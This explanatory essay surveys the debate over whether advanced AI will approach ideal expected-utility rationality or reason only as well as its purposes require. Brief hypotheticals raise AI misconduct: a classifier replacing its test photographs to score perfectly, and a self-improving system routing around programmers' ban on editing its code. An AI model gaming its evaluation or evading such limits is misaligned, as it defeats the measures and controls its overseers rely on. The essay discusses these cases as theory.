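# Whether advanced AI will approach optimal rationality or reason only as well as its purposes require

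## What it means for reasoning to be optimal, bounded or good enough

Theories of rationality set out how a person, firm or machine ought to form beliefs and choose actions. The strictest describes an ideal reasoner with no limit on computation. Its beliefs are consistent and include everything that follows from them, its degrees of belief obey the rules of probability, and it chooses actions that maximise expected utility (the sum of the values of an action's possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability). Economists based their model of "economic man" on this ideal, and AI researchers borrowed it. Naudé (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Economics of Decision-Making*, treats expected utility theory as the shared foundation of economics and modern data-based AI.

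People do not reason like this. Hertwig and Kozyreva recount how Herbert Simon, an economist who also worked on early AI, objected in 1955 to the model's assumptions of perfection and unlimited logical insight. He wanted a theory of "bounded rationality" that fit the information and computing capacity real organisms have. People still disagree about whether advanced AI systems will come close to the ideal or settle at whatever level of rationality is worthwhile for their work. A fair amount of this disagreement comes from people using "optimal" and "rational" in different senses.

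### The ideal in three parts

The first part is logic. Beliefs are consistent when they contain no contradiction. A dispatcher who believes that the depot stays shut after six on weekdays, that today is Tuesday, and that the depot will be open at seven this evening holds beliefs that cannot all be true. Logic also demands closure, which means that a set of beliefs contains everything its members imply. If the dispatcher holds the first two beliefs and has no opinion about seven o'clock, her beliefs are consistent but not closed, because she has not concluded that the depot will be shut then.

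In general this is an enormous demand, though it looks harmless with depots. Philosophers call the full version logical omniscience. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Logic* defines a logically omniscient agent as one that, whenever it knows every statement in a set, also knows everything that follows logically from that set. Such an agent knows every theorem of logic. If it knows the rules of chess, it also knows whether White can force a win, because the rules determine the answer. Jaakko Hintikka, whose 1962 book *Knowledge and Belief* shaped the field, saw at once that a person may know one thing and fail to see that it entails another, particularly when both are complicated.

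Some standards demand less. Jago (2007), in *Hintikka and Cresswell on Logical Omniscience*, separates several properties that usually occur together, such as knowing all valid sentences and knowing everything that one's knowledge entails. Alspector-Kelly, in *Epistemic Closure*, discusses a principle that covers only conclusions the agent has actually deduced: if you know P, and believe Q because P implies it, then you know Q. A reasoner could satisfy that principle while deducing almost none of the consequences of its beliefs. So "perfectly logical" might mean making no invalid inferences or drawing every valid one, and a system that does the second is much harder to build.

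Most beliefs come in degrees, so the second part of the ideal is probabilistic coherence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* describes the laws of probability as constraints on rational degrees of belief. A forecaster who gives rain a 70% chance and no rain a 40% chance breaks these laws, since the two must add up to 100%. A driver also breaks them by thinking it more likely that the bridge is closed and traffic is heavy than that the bridge is closed. Such incoherence exposes an agent to sets of bets that together lose money whatever happens. This resembles a money pump, a series of trades that are each acceptable to the agent but leave it worse off by its own preferences.

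Coherence allows a forecaster to give 99% to snow in July, as long as they give 1% to no snow. Yet it is also very demanding, because it again requires logical omniscience. The statistician Leonard Savage, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality*, imagined a person who has to bet on a remote digit of π. To comply fully with the theory, that person would have to compute the digit, even if the computation cost more than the prize. Savage wondered whether the theory could account for the cost of thinking, and suspected, but could not show, that trying to do so would lead to paradox.

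The third part concerns choice. Call a list of possible consequences, exactly one of which will happen, together with their probabilities, a prospect. Its expected utility is

$$V(P) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} p_i \, u(x_i)$$

where $P$ is the prospect, $V(P)$ is its expected utility, $n$ is the number of possible consequences, $x_i$ is the $i$-th consequence, $p_i$ is the probability of that consequence (the $p_i$ add up to 1), and $u(x_i)$ is its utility, a number for how much the agent values it. The sign $\sum$ means: multiply each probability by its utility and add up the results. The ideal agent takes the prospect with the highest $V$. Suppose a gamble carries an even chance of losing €10 or winning €20, and each euro is worth one unit of utility. Its expected utility is ½ × (−10) + ½ × 20 = 5. If the chance of losing rises to two thirds, the figure falls to 0, and the agent should prefer the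 first gamble.

The utility numbers come from preferences. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s that an agent whose preferences meet three conditions will choose as if it were maximising some such $V$, though it need not calculate $V$. The first condition, order, is that the agent can compare any two prospects, and that if it ranks P at least as high as Q, and Q at least as high as R, it ranks P at least as high as R. The second, continuity, is roughly that if a prospect ranks between two others, some mixture of those two is exactly as good as it. The third, independence, is that mixing the same third prospect into both sides of a comparison does not reverse it.

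Russell and Subramanian point out in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* that perfect rationality does not require omniscience, because the expectation is calculated from the agent's own beliefs. An ideal reasoner may not know where the traffic is, but it must know everything that its information entails.

### Four standards for one delivery planner

Suppose a courier firm runs a planning program on a small computer in a van. At eight each morning the program receives 20 addresses, a map and a traffic forecast, and it has two seconds to put the stops in order. The firm wants the round with the shortest expected duration. The stops can be arranged in more than two billion billion orders, though there are far better methods than trying each in turn. Suppose also that one morning the best order, given the map and the forecast, is expected to take 214 minutes. All these figures are invented.

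With unlimited computation, a planner would return that 214-minute order the instant the addresses arrived. Russell and Subramanian call this perfect rationality. They distinguish it from "calculative rationality", which a program has if it eventually returns what would have been the right choice when it started. Their example is a chess program that finds the right move but takes 10<sup>50</sup> times too long. A planner that printed the 214-minute order at noon would be calculatively rational, but the van would leave four hours late.

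If the computer and the two seconds stay fixed, some program that the computer can run will do best over a whole year of mornings. Informally, bounded optimality means running that program. On the morning in question it might produce a 221-minute order, and a program that does worse over the year might get lucky and beat it that day. The variation between mornings matters because if the van faced the same known morning every day, the best program could store the answer and print it without any reasoning.

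A good-enough result, by contrast, only has to meet a set level. If the firm has promised every parcel by noon, any delivery order that takes under 240 minutes will do, and 239 is as acceptable as 214. Simon used the word "satisficing" for searching until an option meets the set level and then stopping.

Lastly, a result can be better than any human's. Suppose the best human dispatcher, with the same map and as much time as she likes, finds an order that takes 232 minutes. A planner's order that takes 228 minutes is better than hers and meets the firm's promise, but it is still 14 minutes longer than the best order. Nobody can tell from one morning's work whether the planner is the best program for its computer.

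How these standards compare also depends on the task, the reasoner's information and the computer's speed. If the firm had promised delivery by eleven, even the ideal order would not be good enough. With three stops, a person finds the best order at a glance, and no machine can improve on it. A dispatcher who knows about the street market on Elm Road may choose a faster route than an ideal reasoner that does not. On a faster computer, the best program might find the 214-minute order within its two seconds, and then perfect rationality and bounded optimality would require the same route.

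### A goal, some information and a budget

It follows that "optimal" means little until someone specifies three things, the first of which is the goal. For example, which of two roads to a hospital is optimal depends on the goal of the trip. The tunnel takes 30 minutes nine times in ten and 90 minutes otherwise, while the ring road always takes 40. If the goal is to minimize average travel time, the tunnel is optimal, since it averages 0.9 × 30 + 0.1 × 90 = 36 minutes. If the goal is to deliver blood within an hour, with utility 1 for arriving on time and 0 for arriving late, the ring road is optimal, since its expected utility is 1 and the tunnel's is 0.9.

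Whether reasoning is optimal also depends on the information available. If a bridge closed at 7:55 and the forecast omits the closure, the planner's best order may send the van to the barrier. That is bad luck and does not show that the planner reasoned badly. Optimality depends on the computing budget too, so a program that can run overnight will differ from one that has two seconds. Ideal rationality assumes an infinite budget.

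Mismatched goals also cause problems outside the example. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi (2023) argue in *(Ir)rationality in AI* that large language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots, have looked irrational because researchers score them by measures that differ from their training goals. Engineers often mix the standards on purpose. For example, they may tune a classifier for the highest accuracy they can get while only requiring its running time and false alarm rate to stay under set limits.

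### Two readings of "as logical as its purposes require"

This phrase can refer to a fixed standard. In that case, the planner stops at the first order it finds that takes under 240 minutes, even if searching for another tenth of a second would save 15 minutes and harm no one.

It can also mean weighing the benefits of further thinking against the time and resources it uses. The planner then keeps thinking for as long as the expected saving is worth more than those resources. It might keep improving a route that already meets the 240-minute target or, if ice cream is melting in the back, set off on one that misses it. The statistician I. J. Good called this "type II" rationality, defined as "the maximization of expected utility taking into account deliberation costs". On this reading, Savage's bettor should work out the digit of π if a machine can do so for next to nothing, but not if it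 costs more than the prize.

When computing gets cheaper, a fixed standard stays the same until someone raises it, but the stopping point set by weighing costs against benefits shifts. Weighing costs against benefits in this way is also a kind of optimising. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes the economist Kenneth Arrow as saying that boundedly rational procedures are fully optimal once one counts the cost of computation. But deciding how long to think also takes thought, and Russell and Subramanian note that this decision is often harder than the original problem.

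### Obeying logic and getting results

A planner can reason without error and still fail because its information is wrong. If it uses last year's map, for example, it may choose a route down a street that has since closed to cars. A planner with incoherent preferences can also do well. It might prefer route A to route B, B to C, and C to A, but if it never has to choose among all three on the same morning, its vans may still finish early.

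AI researchers have long distinguished rational thinking from rational behaviour. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi draw on the standard textbook by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, which makes this distinction and separates a human benchmark from an ideal one for each. Behaviour is rational if it achieves the best expected outcome, and correct inference is one way of getting there. Russell and Subramanian start from what the agent does, "not necessarily what it thinks, or even whether it thinks at all". The literature on bounded rationality similarly distinguishes standards of coherence from standards of accuracy. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, an agent can meet either without the other, and meeting one may even hinder meeting the other.

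Measures of success can also mislead. Fewer than 3% of credit-card transactions are fraudulent, so a detector that labels every transaction legitimate is right more than 97% of the time but catches no fraud.

Some philosophers think that success at achieving goals is the wrong test of rationality. *Normative and Descriptive Rationality* (2018) argues that maximising utility is too thin a notion to count as rationality, and that the standard AI researchers use rests on a description of how humans actually reason. Since so many senses are in use (the encyclopedia's entry on bounded rationality gives seven, in a list not presented as complete), the practical remedy is to state what one is evaluating and against which standard.

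### The question and the positions

Perfectly rational agents do not exist for non-trivial environments, as Russell and Subramanian put it, because choosing takes computation and computation takes time. Naudé likewise points out that AI systems may compute far better than people but still have finite resources. Computation also has a physical limit, since erasing a bit of information releases a minimum amount of heat.

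How close AI systems will get to ideal reasoning is still disputed. As they become more capable, their beliefs and choices across a wide range of tasks may keep moving towards those of an ideal reasoner with the same goals and information. Or they may stop at the point where their tasks, surroundings and computing costs make getting closer not worthwhile, which could be near the ideal or far from it.

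According to the thesis of convergent rationality, AI systems will become more rational as they become more capable, until advanced ones reason almost as an ideal agent would. Opponents expect such systems to remain inconsistent, and to leave conclusions undrawn, wherever this does not hinder their purposes. The theory of bounded optimality is an intermediate position in which the goal is to find the best program that a given machine can run in its environment. That program may closely resemble the ideal reasoner in some settings and hardly at all in others.

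## The case that advanced AI will approach optimal rationality

The best-known argument for convergent rationality comes from Steve Omohundro, an AI researcher whose company was trying to build software that improves itself. He developed the argument between 2007 and 2012. He argues that irrational choices waste things a system values, so a system that can redesign itself will look for the faults behind those choices and repair them. Omohundro (2007), in *Transcript of Singularity Summit Talk*, claims that such a system would converge on the rational agent of economics textbooks whether it started out as a neural network, an evolved program or a theorem prover. He thinks this model will describe AI systems much better than it describes people.

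### Faults that waste resources

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem covers only agents that meet its conditions, and Omohundro pointed out that an AI system that developed in some complicated way may not meet them. He therefore asked what a system loses by violating them. Everything a system does, whether computing or building, takes space, time, matter or free energy (energy that can do work). Omohundro calls a fault a "vulnerability" if it makes a system use up these resources and gain nothing by its own standards.

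Circular preferences are the simplest vulnerability. Someone who prefers San Francisco to Palo Alto, Berkeley to San Francisco, and Palo Alto to Berkeley will keep driving from one to the next, wasting time and money. Inconsistent probabilities are also a vulnerability, because a bookmaker can exploit them for a sure profit. Omohundro's theorem covers choices with known outcomes, choices with known odds, and choices such as bets on horses, where people must judge the odds for themselves. An agent with no vulnerability in any of these must behave as if it were maximising expected utility.

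Natural selection can leave animals with vulnerabilities that their ancestors' environment never exposed. In *AGI-08 Talk*, Omohundro (2009) recalls a bird that mistook its reflection in a shiny car bumper for a rival and flew at it for hours, returning every day for a month. In a world full of such bumpers, males that ignored them would have left more offspring, and the habit would have died out. But the bird's ancestors had never met a bumper, so natural selection had left the fault in place. Omohundro points out that economic competition has the same limit, because rivals put pressure only on the faults they are currently exploiting.

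A system that can examine and rewrite itself can find and repair faults in its design before outside events expose them. It has good reason to do so, since a single improvement benefits every later decision. Omohundro thinks programmers would struggle to stop such a system. If they barred it from changing its own code, for instance, it could build another system to do the work, or run new software on top of the old.

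Omohundro says that the system will have an incentive to eliminate all its irrationalities, but only "if it is not too expensive in terms of resources". Finding and repairing faults takes time and computing power, and a rational system would not spend a year of computing to find a circular preference that wastes an hour. Repairs may also be difficult because, as Omohundro notes, the irrationality of a whole system often comes from a conflict between parts that are each rational, in which case there is no single broken part to replace.

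In his account of memory, for example, a self-improving system would keep a full record of what it learned from meeting a tiger, compress less useful memories, and drop those that will never help it again. This uses storage sensibly, but a system that forgets part of its evidence cannot know everything that the evidence implied. The argument therefore gives good reason to expect a self-improving system to lose the faults that seriously hinder it and are easy to fix. How close it then comes to the ideal depends on how hard the others are to fix.

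### Rationality as an attractor

Omohundro later put the claim in geometrical terms. In a 2012 chapter, *Rational Artificial Intelligence for the Greater Good*, he describes rational economic behaviour as an "attracting subspace" for minds that improve themselves. In this picture, each possible mind is a point, similar minds are close together, and the fully rational ones form a thin surface. A mind moves to a new point each time it modifies itself, and Omohundro claims that these moves tend to lead towards the surface. Rational agents can still have different goals, which put them at different places on the surface.

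Some irrational minds may also be stable. *Why will an AGI be rational?*, a forum post, considers a mind with a strong irrational aversion to changing any of its irrationalities. Such a mind would stay as it is. The post's writer thinks minds like this are artificial and rare, and that most would behave more like an agent that discounts the future inconsistently, which has a reason to restrict its own future choices or rewrite itself. That may be right, but even if few irrational minds are stable, many starting points could lead to them, and the outcome depends on where real AI systems start. Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh object in *AI prediction case study 5* that many people who could improve themselves choose not to.

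### The designer's incentive

Omohundro also has an argument that would work even if no machine ever rewrote itself. *Autonomous systems will be approximately rational* (Omohundro, 2013) asks readers to imagine designing the weapon control program for Iron Dome, Israel's missile defence system. The goal "prevent incoming missiles from causing harm" is inadequate because each interception takes two missiles at $50,000 each and may fail, and the incoming rocket may be a crude device worth a few hundred dollars that is heading for an empty field. The program therefore has to weigh the expected harm against the expected cost of preventing it.

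An invented example shows why the designer would want the program to do this consistently. Suppose interceptions always work. On Monday the program spends $100,000 to stop a rocket whose expected harm is $60,000, and on Tuesday it lets through one whose expected harm is $150,000. If it had saved Monday's two missiles and used them on Tuesday, it would have prevented $90,000 more harm at no extra cost. Designers have a strong motive to find and remove such inconsistencies when lives are at stake, and Omohundro concludes that they will build systems that maximise an expected utility, as far as they can.

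AI systems can approach optimal rationality only to a limited extent, as Omohundro acknowledges in his title. Computing the ideal action in the most direct way takes on the order of $N S^N A^N$ steps, where $N$ is the number of moments at which the system acts, $S$ is the number of things it might sense at each moment, and $A$ is the number of actions open to it. With ten of each, the computation takes about 10<sup>21</sup> steps. Designers therefore have to settle for an approximation, and he modeled how the best one changes as computing power grows.

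The incentive also varies with the product, because a mistake in a missile defence system can kill people, while a mistake in a program that recommends songs wastes only a few minutes of a listener's time. And like the rivals and predators in Omohundro's first argument, designers can act only on the inconsistencies they notice. His case is therefore strongest for expensive, closely watched systems with a goal that someone can write down.

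### Approximating the Bayesian ideal

The ideal takes a great deal of computation in even a small problem, but it may still be relevant to real machines. In *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1* (2012), Luke Muehlhauser, then head of the Singularity Institute, a non-profit that studied the safety of advanced AI, says that finite beings cannot reason exactly as Bayesian probability theory requires, but they can approximate it, and they do better the closer they get. His evidence is the history of science. In his view, science outperformed faith and tradition because it came closer to Bayesian reasoning. It is still a long way from perfect, and he thinks it would do better if scientists tried harder to close the gap.

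Muehlhauser would build an AI system on the same principle. To give it the most accurate possible picture of the world, he would use computable approximations of Bayesian decision theory and of Solomonoff induction, a method of prediction that considers every hypothesis a computer program could express and gives the simpler ones more weight. He accepts that no program can compute Solomonoff induction itself. He claims only that the exact methods are provably optimal for a reasoner with infinite computation, subject to some qualifications, and so show a finite reasoner which direction to go in.

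Muehlhauser also does not think that following the ideal can lead to bad practical decisions. In their dialogue, the AI developer Ben Goertzel had doubted that teaching data analysts to avoid cognitive biases would help as much as, say, a better workplace culture. Muehlhauser answers that if the training lowered the project's expected value, it would be rational, as he understands the term, to skip it. This makes his position hard to fault, but it also means that the value of better reasoning has to be weighed against the time and computation it takes. Science may well have gained a great deal by moving from tradition towards probability theory, but a machine already close to the ideal would not necessarily gain enough from the next step to justify the resources. Goertzel's own objection was that no theorem shows probability theory to be the best guide when computation is scarce.

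### Errors that die with the designer

Sometimes a fault prevents a system from noticing anything wrong, so the system cannot repair it. The system might still build a successor without the fault. A commenter called dxu gave an example in the discussion of *Let's talk about "Convergent Rationality"*, a 2019 post by the machine-learning researcher David Krueger.

Suppose an agent is perfectly rational except that its programmers have made it certain that 51 is prime (it is 3 × 17). Under Bayes' rule, no evidence can shift a probability of 1, so the agent will never stop believing this. When it designs a successor, it has no particular reason to care what the successor believes about 51. Even if it did care, it would see no need to build the belief in, because it thinks any competent reasoner can work out that 51 is prime. The successor therefore lacks the fixed belief, does the division and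 gets the right answer.

The same may happen to decision rules. Causal decision theory tells an agent to judge an action only by what the action causes. According to dxu, an agent that follows this theory would give its successors a different rule if it could, though some philosophers maintain that causal decision theory is rational. Even a preference can disappear this way. In another of dxu's examples, a machine that wants to make paperclips also hates the thought of anyone printing a certain meaningless string of 64 characters, and it would leave this dislike out of its successor. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who took part in the discussion, calls such a preference self-defeating, since the agent is more likely to get its way without the preference.

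As dxu admits, these agents are all rational apart from one small fault, and thoroughly irrational minds, as human minds perhaps are, may have no such tendency. A system that builds its successor by copying its own code and adding to it also passes on the false belief. A careful agent would test the successor before switching it on, but an agent that is certain 51 is prime would mistake the right answer for a bug.

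Other faults seem likely to survive. Donald Hobson, another commenter, expects an agent that cares only about the next hour to build a successor that cares only about that same hour, even long after it has passed. The agent would build the successor to serve the goals it has at the time.

### Errors that humans cannot find

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Singularity Institute, makes a weaker claim that does not require any system to reach the ideal. *Sufficiently optimized agents appear coherent*, a page he wrote for the explanatory website Arbital, grants that perfect coherence requires too much computation for any agent with limited computing power. Suppose such an agent gives a difficult theorem a 30% chance of being true. Someone then asks it how likely the theorem and a certain lemma (a smaller result that helps to prove it) are to both be true. The lemma shows the agent how a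 proof might go, so it answers 50%. These answers break the laws of probability in the same way as the driver's beliefs about the bridge and the traffic, even if the agent would now raise its first figure.

Yudkowsky expects advanced agents to have flaws of this sort, but not ones that humans can foresee. Incoherence shows up as behaviour that is plainly worse than some alternative. If computing the alternative takes little computation, strong and general optimisation should remove the behaviour, whether the pressure comes from programmers, training or the agent itself. Nobody has to recognise the behaviour as irrational, only as a loss. An advanced agent can also predict any flaw that a human could, and eliminate it first, so the agent will look coherent from the outside.

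Yudkowsky has a related notion of "efficiency", which he defines relative to an observer and a domain. According to Arbital's *Epistemic and instrumental efficiency*, an agent is epistemically efficient relative to you if you cannot predict the direction in which its estimates will be wrong. A superintelligence would not know exactly how many hydrogen atoms are in a star, but you should not expect to know in advance that its estimate will be 10% too high, because it could use your reasoning to correct the estimate. He compares such an agent to the stock market, where prices are often wrong but hardly anyone can reliably predict which way they will move over the next month.

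An agent is instrumentally efficient relative to you if its strategy does at least as well, by its own preferences, as the best one you can think of. Chess programs already meet this standard for most people. When such a program makes a surprising move, Arbital's *Time-machine metaphor for efficient agents* recommends assuming that it has seen something you missed, or that the move you favoured was worse than it looked. Yudkowsky knew of no instrumentally efficient agents outside narrow domains such as chess. He did not count corporations, since outsiders often spot their mistakes years before management corrects them.

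A reader of the efficiency page offered a short proof that a superintelligence must be efficient at everything. Suppose humans could predict an error that a superintelligence makes. The superintelligence is better than humans at predicting its own errors, so it could predict this one too. It would never knowingly keep a bias, so the error cannot exist. This last premise is the weak point, because a superintelligence might knowingly keep a bias if correcting it would set back its goals more than the bias does.

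We can infer little from an agent's efficiency about how far it is from the ideal. When the delivery planner found its 221-minute round, it was efficient relative to the human dispatcher because she could not find a better one, but the round was still seven minutes longer than the best possible round. Yudkowsky's claim would remain true even if advanced systems stopped well short of optimal rationality, provided they were beyond what people can check.

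He lists several ways even the weaker claim could fail. Some inconsistencies may be so harmless that removing them isn't worth even a tiny amount of computing, though then nobody could exploit them. Developers might make a system powerful by running fixed algorithms on enormous amounts of hardware and somehow prevent it from modifying itself or building other agents. There may also be something better than probability theory and expected utility that no human has discovered. And because so many kinds of mind are possible, he thinks at least some highly optimised ones would very likely look incoherent to us.

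### Where convergence might stop

The most direct test of the general thesis is Krueger (2019), the post that prompted the "51 is prime" example. Krueger coined the term "convergent rationality" because he suspected that many disputes about AI risk came down to this thesis, which people at MIRI, the Singularity Institute's successor, largely believed and most machine-learning researchers thought confused. He suspects that a strong version is wrong. He writes that Omohundro's argument seems to assume a system that is already fairly rational, and he doubts that every AI system is or will become one.

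Krueger's main example is a classifier, a program that sorts items into categories. Suppose it has to tell cats from dogs in photographs, some of which are too blurred for anyone to judge. Better predictions alone cannot get it a perfect score. If it could replace the test photographs with pictures of cats, though, it could answer "cat" every time and score 100%. An agent that valued its score above all else would do so. In Krueger's experience, ordinary classifiers do not, even when they have the opportunity. When a reader asked for an example, Krueger mentioned unpublished work of his own and a similar experiment with a short-sighted agent that learned by trial and error.

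This is fairly thin evidence, and the classifier is not obviously irrational. Training adjusts it to label whatever photographs it receives, and ordinarily does not reward it for changing them. If it has no goal of getting a high score, it wastes nothing by leaving the test alone, and Omohundro's argument does not apply to it. The example does show that a program can keep getting better at a task without starting to pursue its score by any available means. A strong version of convergent rationality predicts that it would start to do so, given enough capacity and pressure to improve.

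Krueger thinks the main argument against the thesis is that rationality looks like a design choice. Developers can make an agent short-sighted, give it a mistaken model of its surroundings or restrict the hypotheses it can consider. Such an agent may be extremely competent at pursuing a goal without being very rational.

Such restrictions can fail, however. One commenter quoted an OpenAI blog post about simulated robots whose control program had no internal memory. The developers believed that the robot sometimes stored information in the position of its arms. Training may also produce an agent that nobody meant to build. Krueger finds it broadly plausible that the easiest solution to a complex enough task is a program that hands the problem to an agent-like process inside it. If so, developers do not entirely control whether a system contains an agent.

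He also proposes that self-improvement may have a ceiling. If you start at 1 and keep adding 1, you eventually reach every whole number, but you never reach ω, the first infinite number, which comes after all of them. Similarly, an agent might keep improving by its own standards and never adopt a different kind of reasoning, because it would already have to reason that way to see why it should. Krueger's example is again causal decision theory. As he understands it, an agent that follows this theory would want to switch to a rival theory but could not fully do so. The comparison with ω is only an analogy, and he offers no proof that such barriers exist. He adds that random changes and evolutionary pressure might get AI systems past a barrier that self-improvement cannot cross.

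Byrnes objected to the thesis on different grounds. He pictured the possible sets of goals and inclinations an AI might have as a flat plain with dangerous patches scattered over it. On the convergent view, as he understood it, the plain is a basin in which everything slides towards the pursuit of consequences. He saw no such systematic force, and expected goal-seeking machines only because people would choose to build them for their usefulness. Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, also holds that the thesis is true only to the extent that people build goal-directed agents, and he cites Google Maps as a useful system that is not a goal-directed agent. A later critic, in *Contra "Strong Coherence"*, doubts that deep learning will produce strongly coherent agents at all.

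After reading dxu's examples, Byrnes listed some exceptions. Competing preferences within a system might settle in favour of one of them, self-defeating preferences might vanish, and evolution among AI systems that copy themselves would favour whatever helps them spread. The first exception on his list was an agent with a goal in the outside world. He expects such an agent to pursue its goal more and more rationally and to erase irrational behaviour that its programmers built in. He does not count this against his view, because the goal stays the same. But this prediction is very close to what Omohundro claimed. They differ mainly over whether an AI system will come to have such a goal.

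Katja Grace (2021), of the research group AI Impacts, argues in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* that the disadvantages of incoherence could affect a real system in three ways. The agent may have an incentive to reform its own preferences, the people or processes that produce it may have an incentive to make it more coherent, and coherent agents may outcompete incoherent ones. A companion page, AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021), describes a "non-zero pressure" towards coherence in systems that are already at least minimally goal-directed, but denies that advanced AI must end up coherent. That pressure may be too weak to outweigh the effort of fixing the incoherence.

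Abram Demski, who works on the theory of rational agents, replied to Krueger that the discussion had overlooked the burden of proof. He does not hold the convergence thesis himself and claims only that it is not obviously false. But he thinks that if it has even a 1% chance of being true, most of its practical implications already apply, so anyone whose safety plan relies on AI systems staying irrational needs strong arguments that they will. He does not extend this burden to every imaginable danger. For example, nobody had to refute convergent rationality before testing an atomic bomb. With AI, he sees at least some reason for concern, because the intelligent things we know of in nature are also comparatively rational. And even if one kind of system never became rational by itself, someone could use the same technology to build one that did.

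Krueger largely agreed, although he would rather reduce risk as fast as possible than wait for solutions that deserve high confidence. Demski's point is about caution and would hold even if the thesis were 99% likely to be false.

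## The case that AI will be only as logical as its purposes require

The opposing view grew out of research on how people and animals make decisions, particularly two papers from 1955 and 1956 in which Herbert Simon set out satisficing as a procedure. He was mainly concerned with people and organisations, but he hoped that studying different definitions of rationality would also help in designing computers.

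### Searching until something is good enough

The house seller in Simon's *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* regards $15,000 as an acceptable price. Simon calls this boundary between satisfactory and unsatisfactory the "aspiration level", a term he took from psychology. If offers arrive one at a time and she has to accept or refuse each before seeing the next, she takes the first one that reaches her level. She would prefer $25,000 to $16,000, but she never has both offers to choose between.

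The level also rises if satisfactory options are easy to find. If they are hard to find, it falls until one qualifies, though a more persistent searcher may instead keep the level the same and look at a wider range of options.

This procedure can greatly reduce the amount of thinking required. A chess player who satisfices looks for a move that leads to a clearly won position whatever the opponent replies, and doesn't check whether some other move also wins. Simon tried this on two middle-game positions. Eight moves by each side allow about 10<sup>24</sup> legal continuations, but he had to examine fewer than 100 in each position.

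A seller who knew the odds of every future offer could calculate the best level to set. Simon proves that her acceptance price today should equal what she can expect to get if she refuses today's offers and chooses optimally from tomorrow on. In a compact notation,

$$d_i = E[\max(y_{i+1},\, d_{i+1})]$$

where $d_i$ is her acceptance price on day $i$, $y_{i+1}$ is the highest offer on the following day, max picks the larger of the two amounts, and $E$ is the average over all possible offers, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose she has three days to sell and gets one offer a day, which is equally likely to be $200,000, $250,000 or $300,000. On the last day she must take whatever comes, which is worth $250,000 on average, so on the second day she should refuse anything lower. That makes waiting for the second day worth (250,000 + 250,000 + 300,000) / 3, or about $267,000. On the first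 day, therefore, she should hold out for $300,000.

To do this in real life, the seller would need almost complete information about the offers on every later day. Simon's seller lacks that information, so she starts with a high price and adjusts it as offers come in, "without ever making probability calculations". Advanced AI systems would often be in the same position, because a seller can't learn what next week's buyers will bid by using a faster processor.

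In the 1956 paper, Simon turned from the organism to its environment, and Miłkowski (2016), in *Models of Environment*, counts the environment's structure among the most important factors in Simon's theory. An invented example shows why. An animal walks at random until it sees food. Each move brings 1,000 new places into view, one place in 10,000 has food, and the animal can go 100 moves without eating. Its chance of starving before it sees any food is 0.9999<sup>100,000</sup>, or about 1 in 22,000, so planning its route would hardly help. If food were ten times rarer, the animal would starve more than a third of the time, and a better way of searching could save its life.

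Simon thought natural selection worked the same way. He writes in his autobiography, which Collins quotes in *Simon’s Models of My Life*, that evolution "postulates satisficing, not optimizing", because survivors only have to be fitter than their losing competitors. That standard rises whenever the competitors improve, so the comparison is less reassuring than it might seem.

### How much logic an agent needs

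In *Minimal Rationality*, the philosopher Christopher Cherniak (1981) argued that an agent must draw some of the consequences of its beliefs, but not all of them, to count as having those beliefs. If an agent never acted on its supposed beliefs, we would have no grounds for saying that it had them, and no finite agent could draw every consequence. Cherniak therefore requires an agent to make some of the inferences that would help it choose suitable actions, and to remove some of the inconsistencies among its beliefs.

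The inferences people make depend partly on memory. According to Cherniak's *Rationality and the Structure of Human Memory* (1983), people can hold only about six items in short-term memory, and they can reason only from the beliefs that are there. The rest stay in long-term memory, sorted into something like files. Cherniak describes a man called Smith who holds a lit match to a gasoline tank to see whether it is empty. Smith knows that flames ignite gasoline, but he has filed that fact under ways to start a fire and the match under sources of light, so he doesn't connect the two.

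Scientists make the same kind of mistake. For at least a decade before Alexander Fleming discovered penicillin, many microbiologists knew that moulds cause clear spots in bacterial cultures, and that a clear spot means the bacteria are not growing. They seem to have treated the first fact as a laboratory nuisance and the second as theory. They did not realize that the mould might be releasing something that acted against the bacteria.

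The files are still useful because they let people find a memory without searching through everything they know. They also make it likely that a large set of beliefs contains contradictions its owner has not noticed. Cherniak thinks it can be reasonable to accept this. Someone who believes that at least one of her beliefs is false has made her beliefs inconsistent as a whole, but if she has a vast number of them, she is almost certainly right. It would be absurd, however, for her to hold a particular belief while saying that it is false.

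Cherniak's conditions are a minimum. Under them, a system can have beliefs and pursue goals even if it holds contradictions and misses obvious conclusions, but they give no reason to expect an advanced system to stay near the minimum. Smith's mistake was certainly not a sensible way to save effort. A machine that could compare thousands of beliefs at once might avoid it, and Cherniak himself says that his model of memory does not cover every possible rational agent.

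Another philosopher, Gilbert Harman, gave a reason for leaving conclusions undrawn that applies however much memory a reasoner has. If the depot is shut, then the depot is shut or the moon is made of cheese, the depot is shut or the moon is made of chalk, and so on without end. In his 1986 book *Change in View*, Harman advised people not to clutter their minds with such trivialities. He also distinguished what a belief implies from what one ought to infer. Suppose a customer believes that her parcel left on Monday and that every parcel sent on Monday arrives by Wednesday. Together these beliefs imply that the parcel has come by Thursday, but if Thursday arrives and she has no parcel, she should give up one of them.

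Harman's advice is a strong objection to any system that tries to store everything it could deduce, but a much weaker one to a system that can work out a consequence when it needs one. The delivery planner, for example, stores a map instead of a list of all possible routes, and loses nothing by this if it can find a good route each morning.

### Probability theory on a limited budget

Simon and Cherniak described reasoners that fall short of an ideal, but Ben Goertzel doubted that this ideal was the right one for real minds to imitate. In his first exchange with Muehlhauser (Muehlhauser and Goertzel), he disputed two standard arguments for probability theory. One is the mathematician Bruno de Finetti's "Dutch book" argument, which concerns sets of bets that lose money whatever happens. The other is the physicist Richard Cox's derivation of the rules of probability from a few conditions that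 any measure of plausibility should meet.

One of Cox's conditions is, roughly, that different ways of reaching the same conclusion must give it the same probability. Suppose a chess player gives White a 60% chance of winning after counting the pieces, and a 45% chance after playing out a few lines. To be sure that every way of judging the position gave the same figure, she might have to work through the entire game. Goertzel objects that only a mind with unlimited computing power could meet the condition. He makes the same objection to the assumptions behind de Finetti's argument, and concludes that neither result applies to real intelligences.

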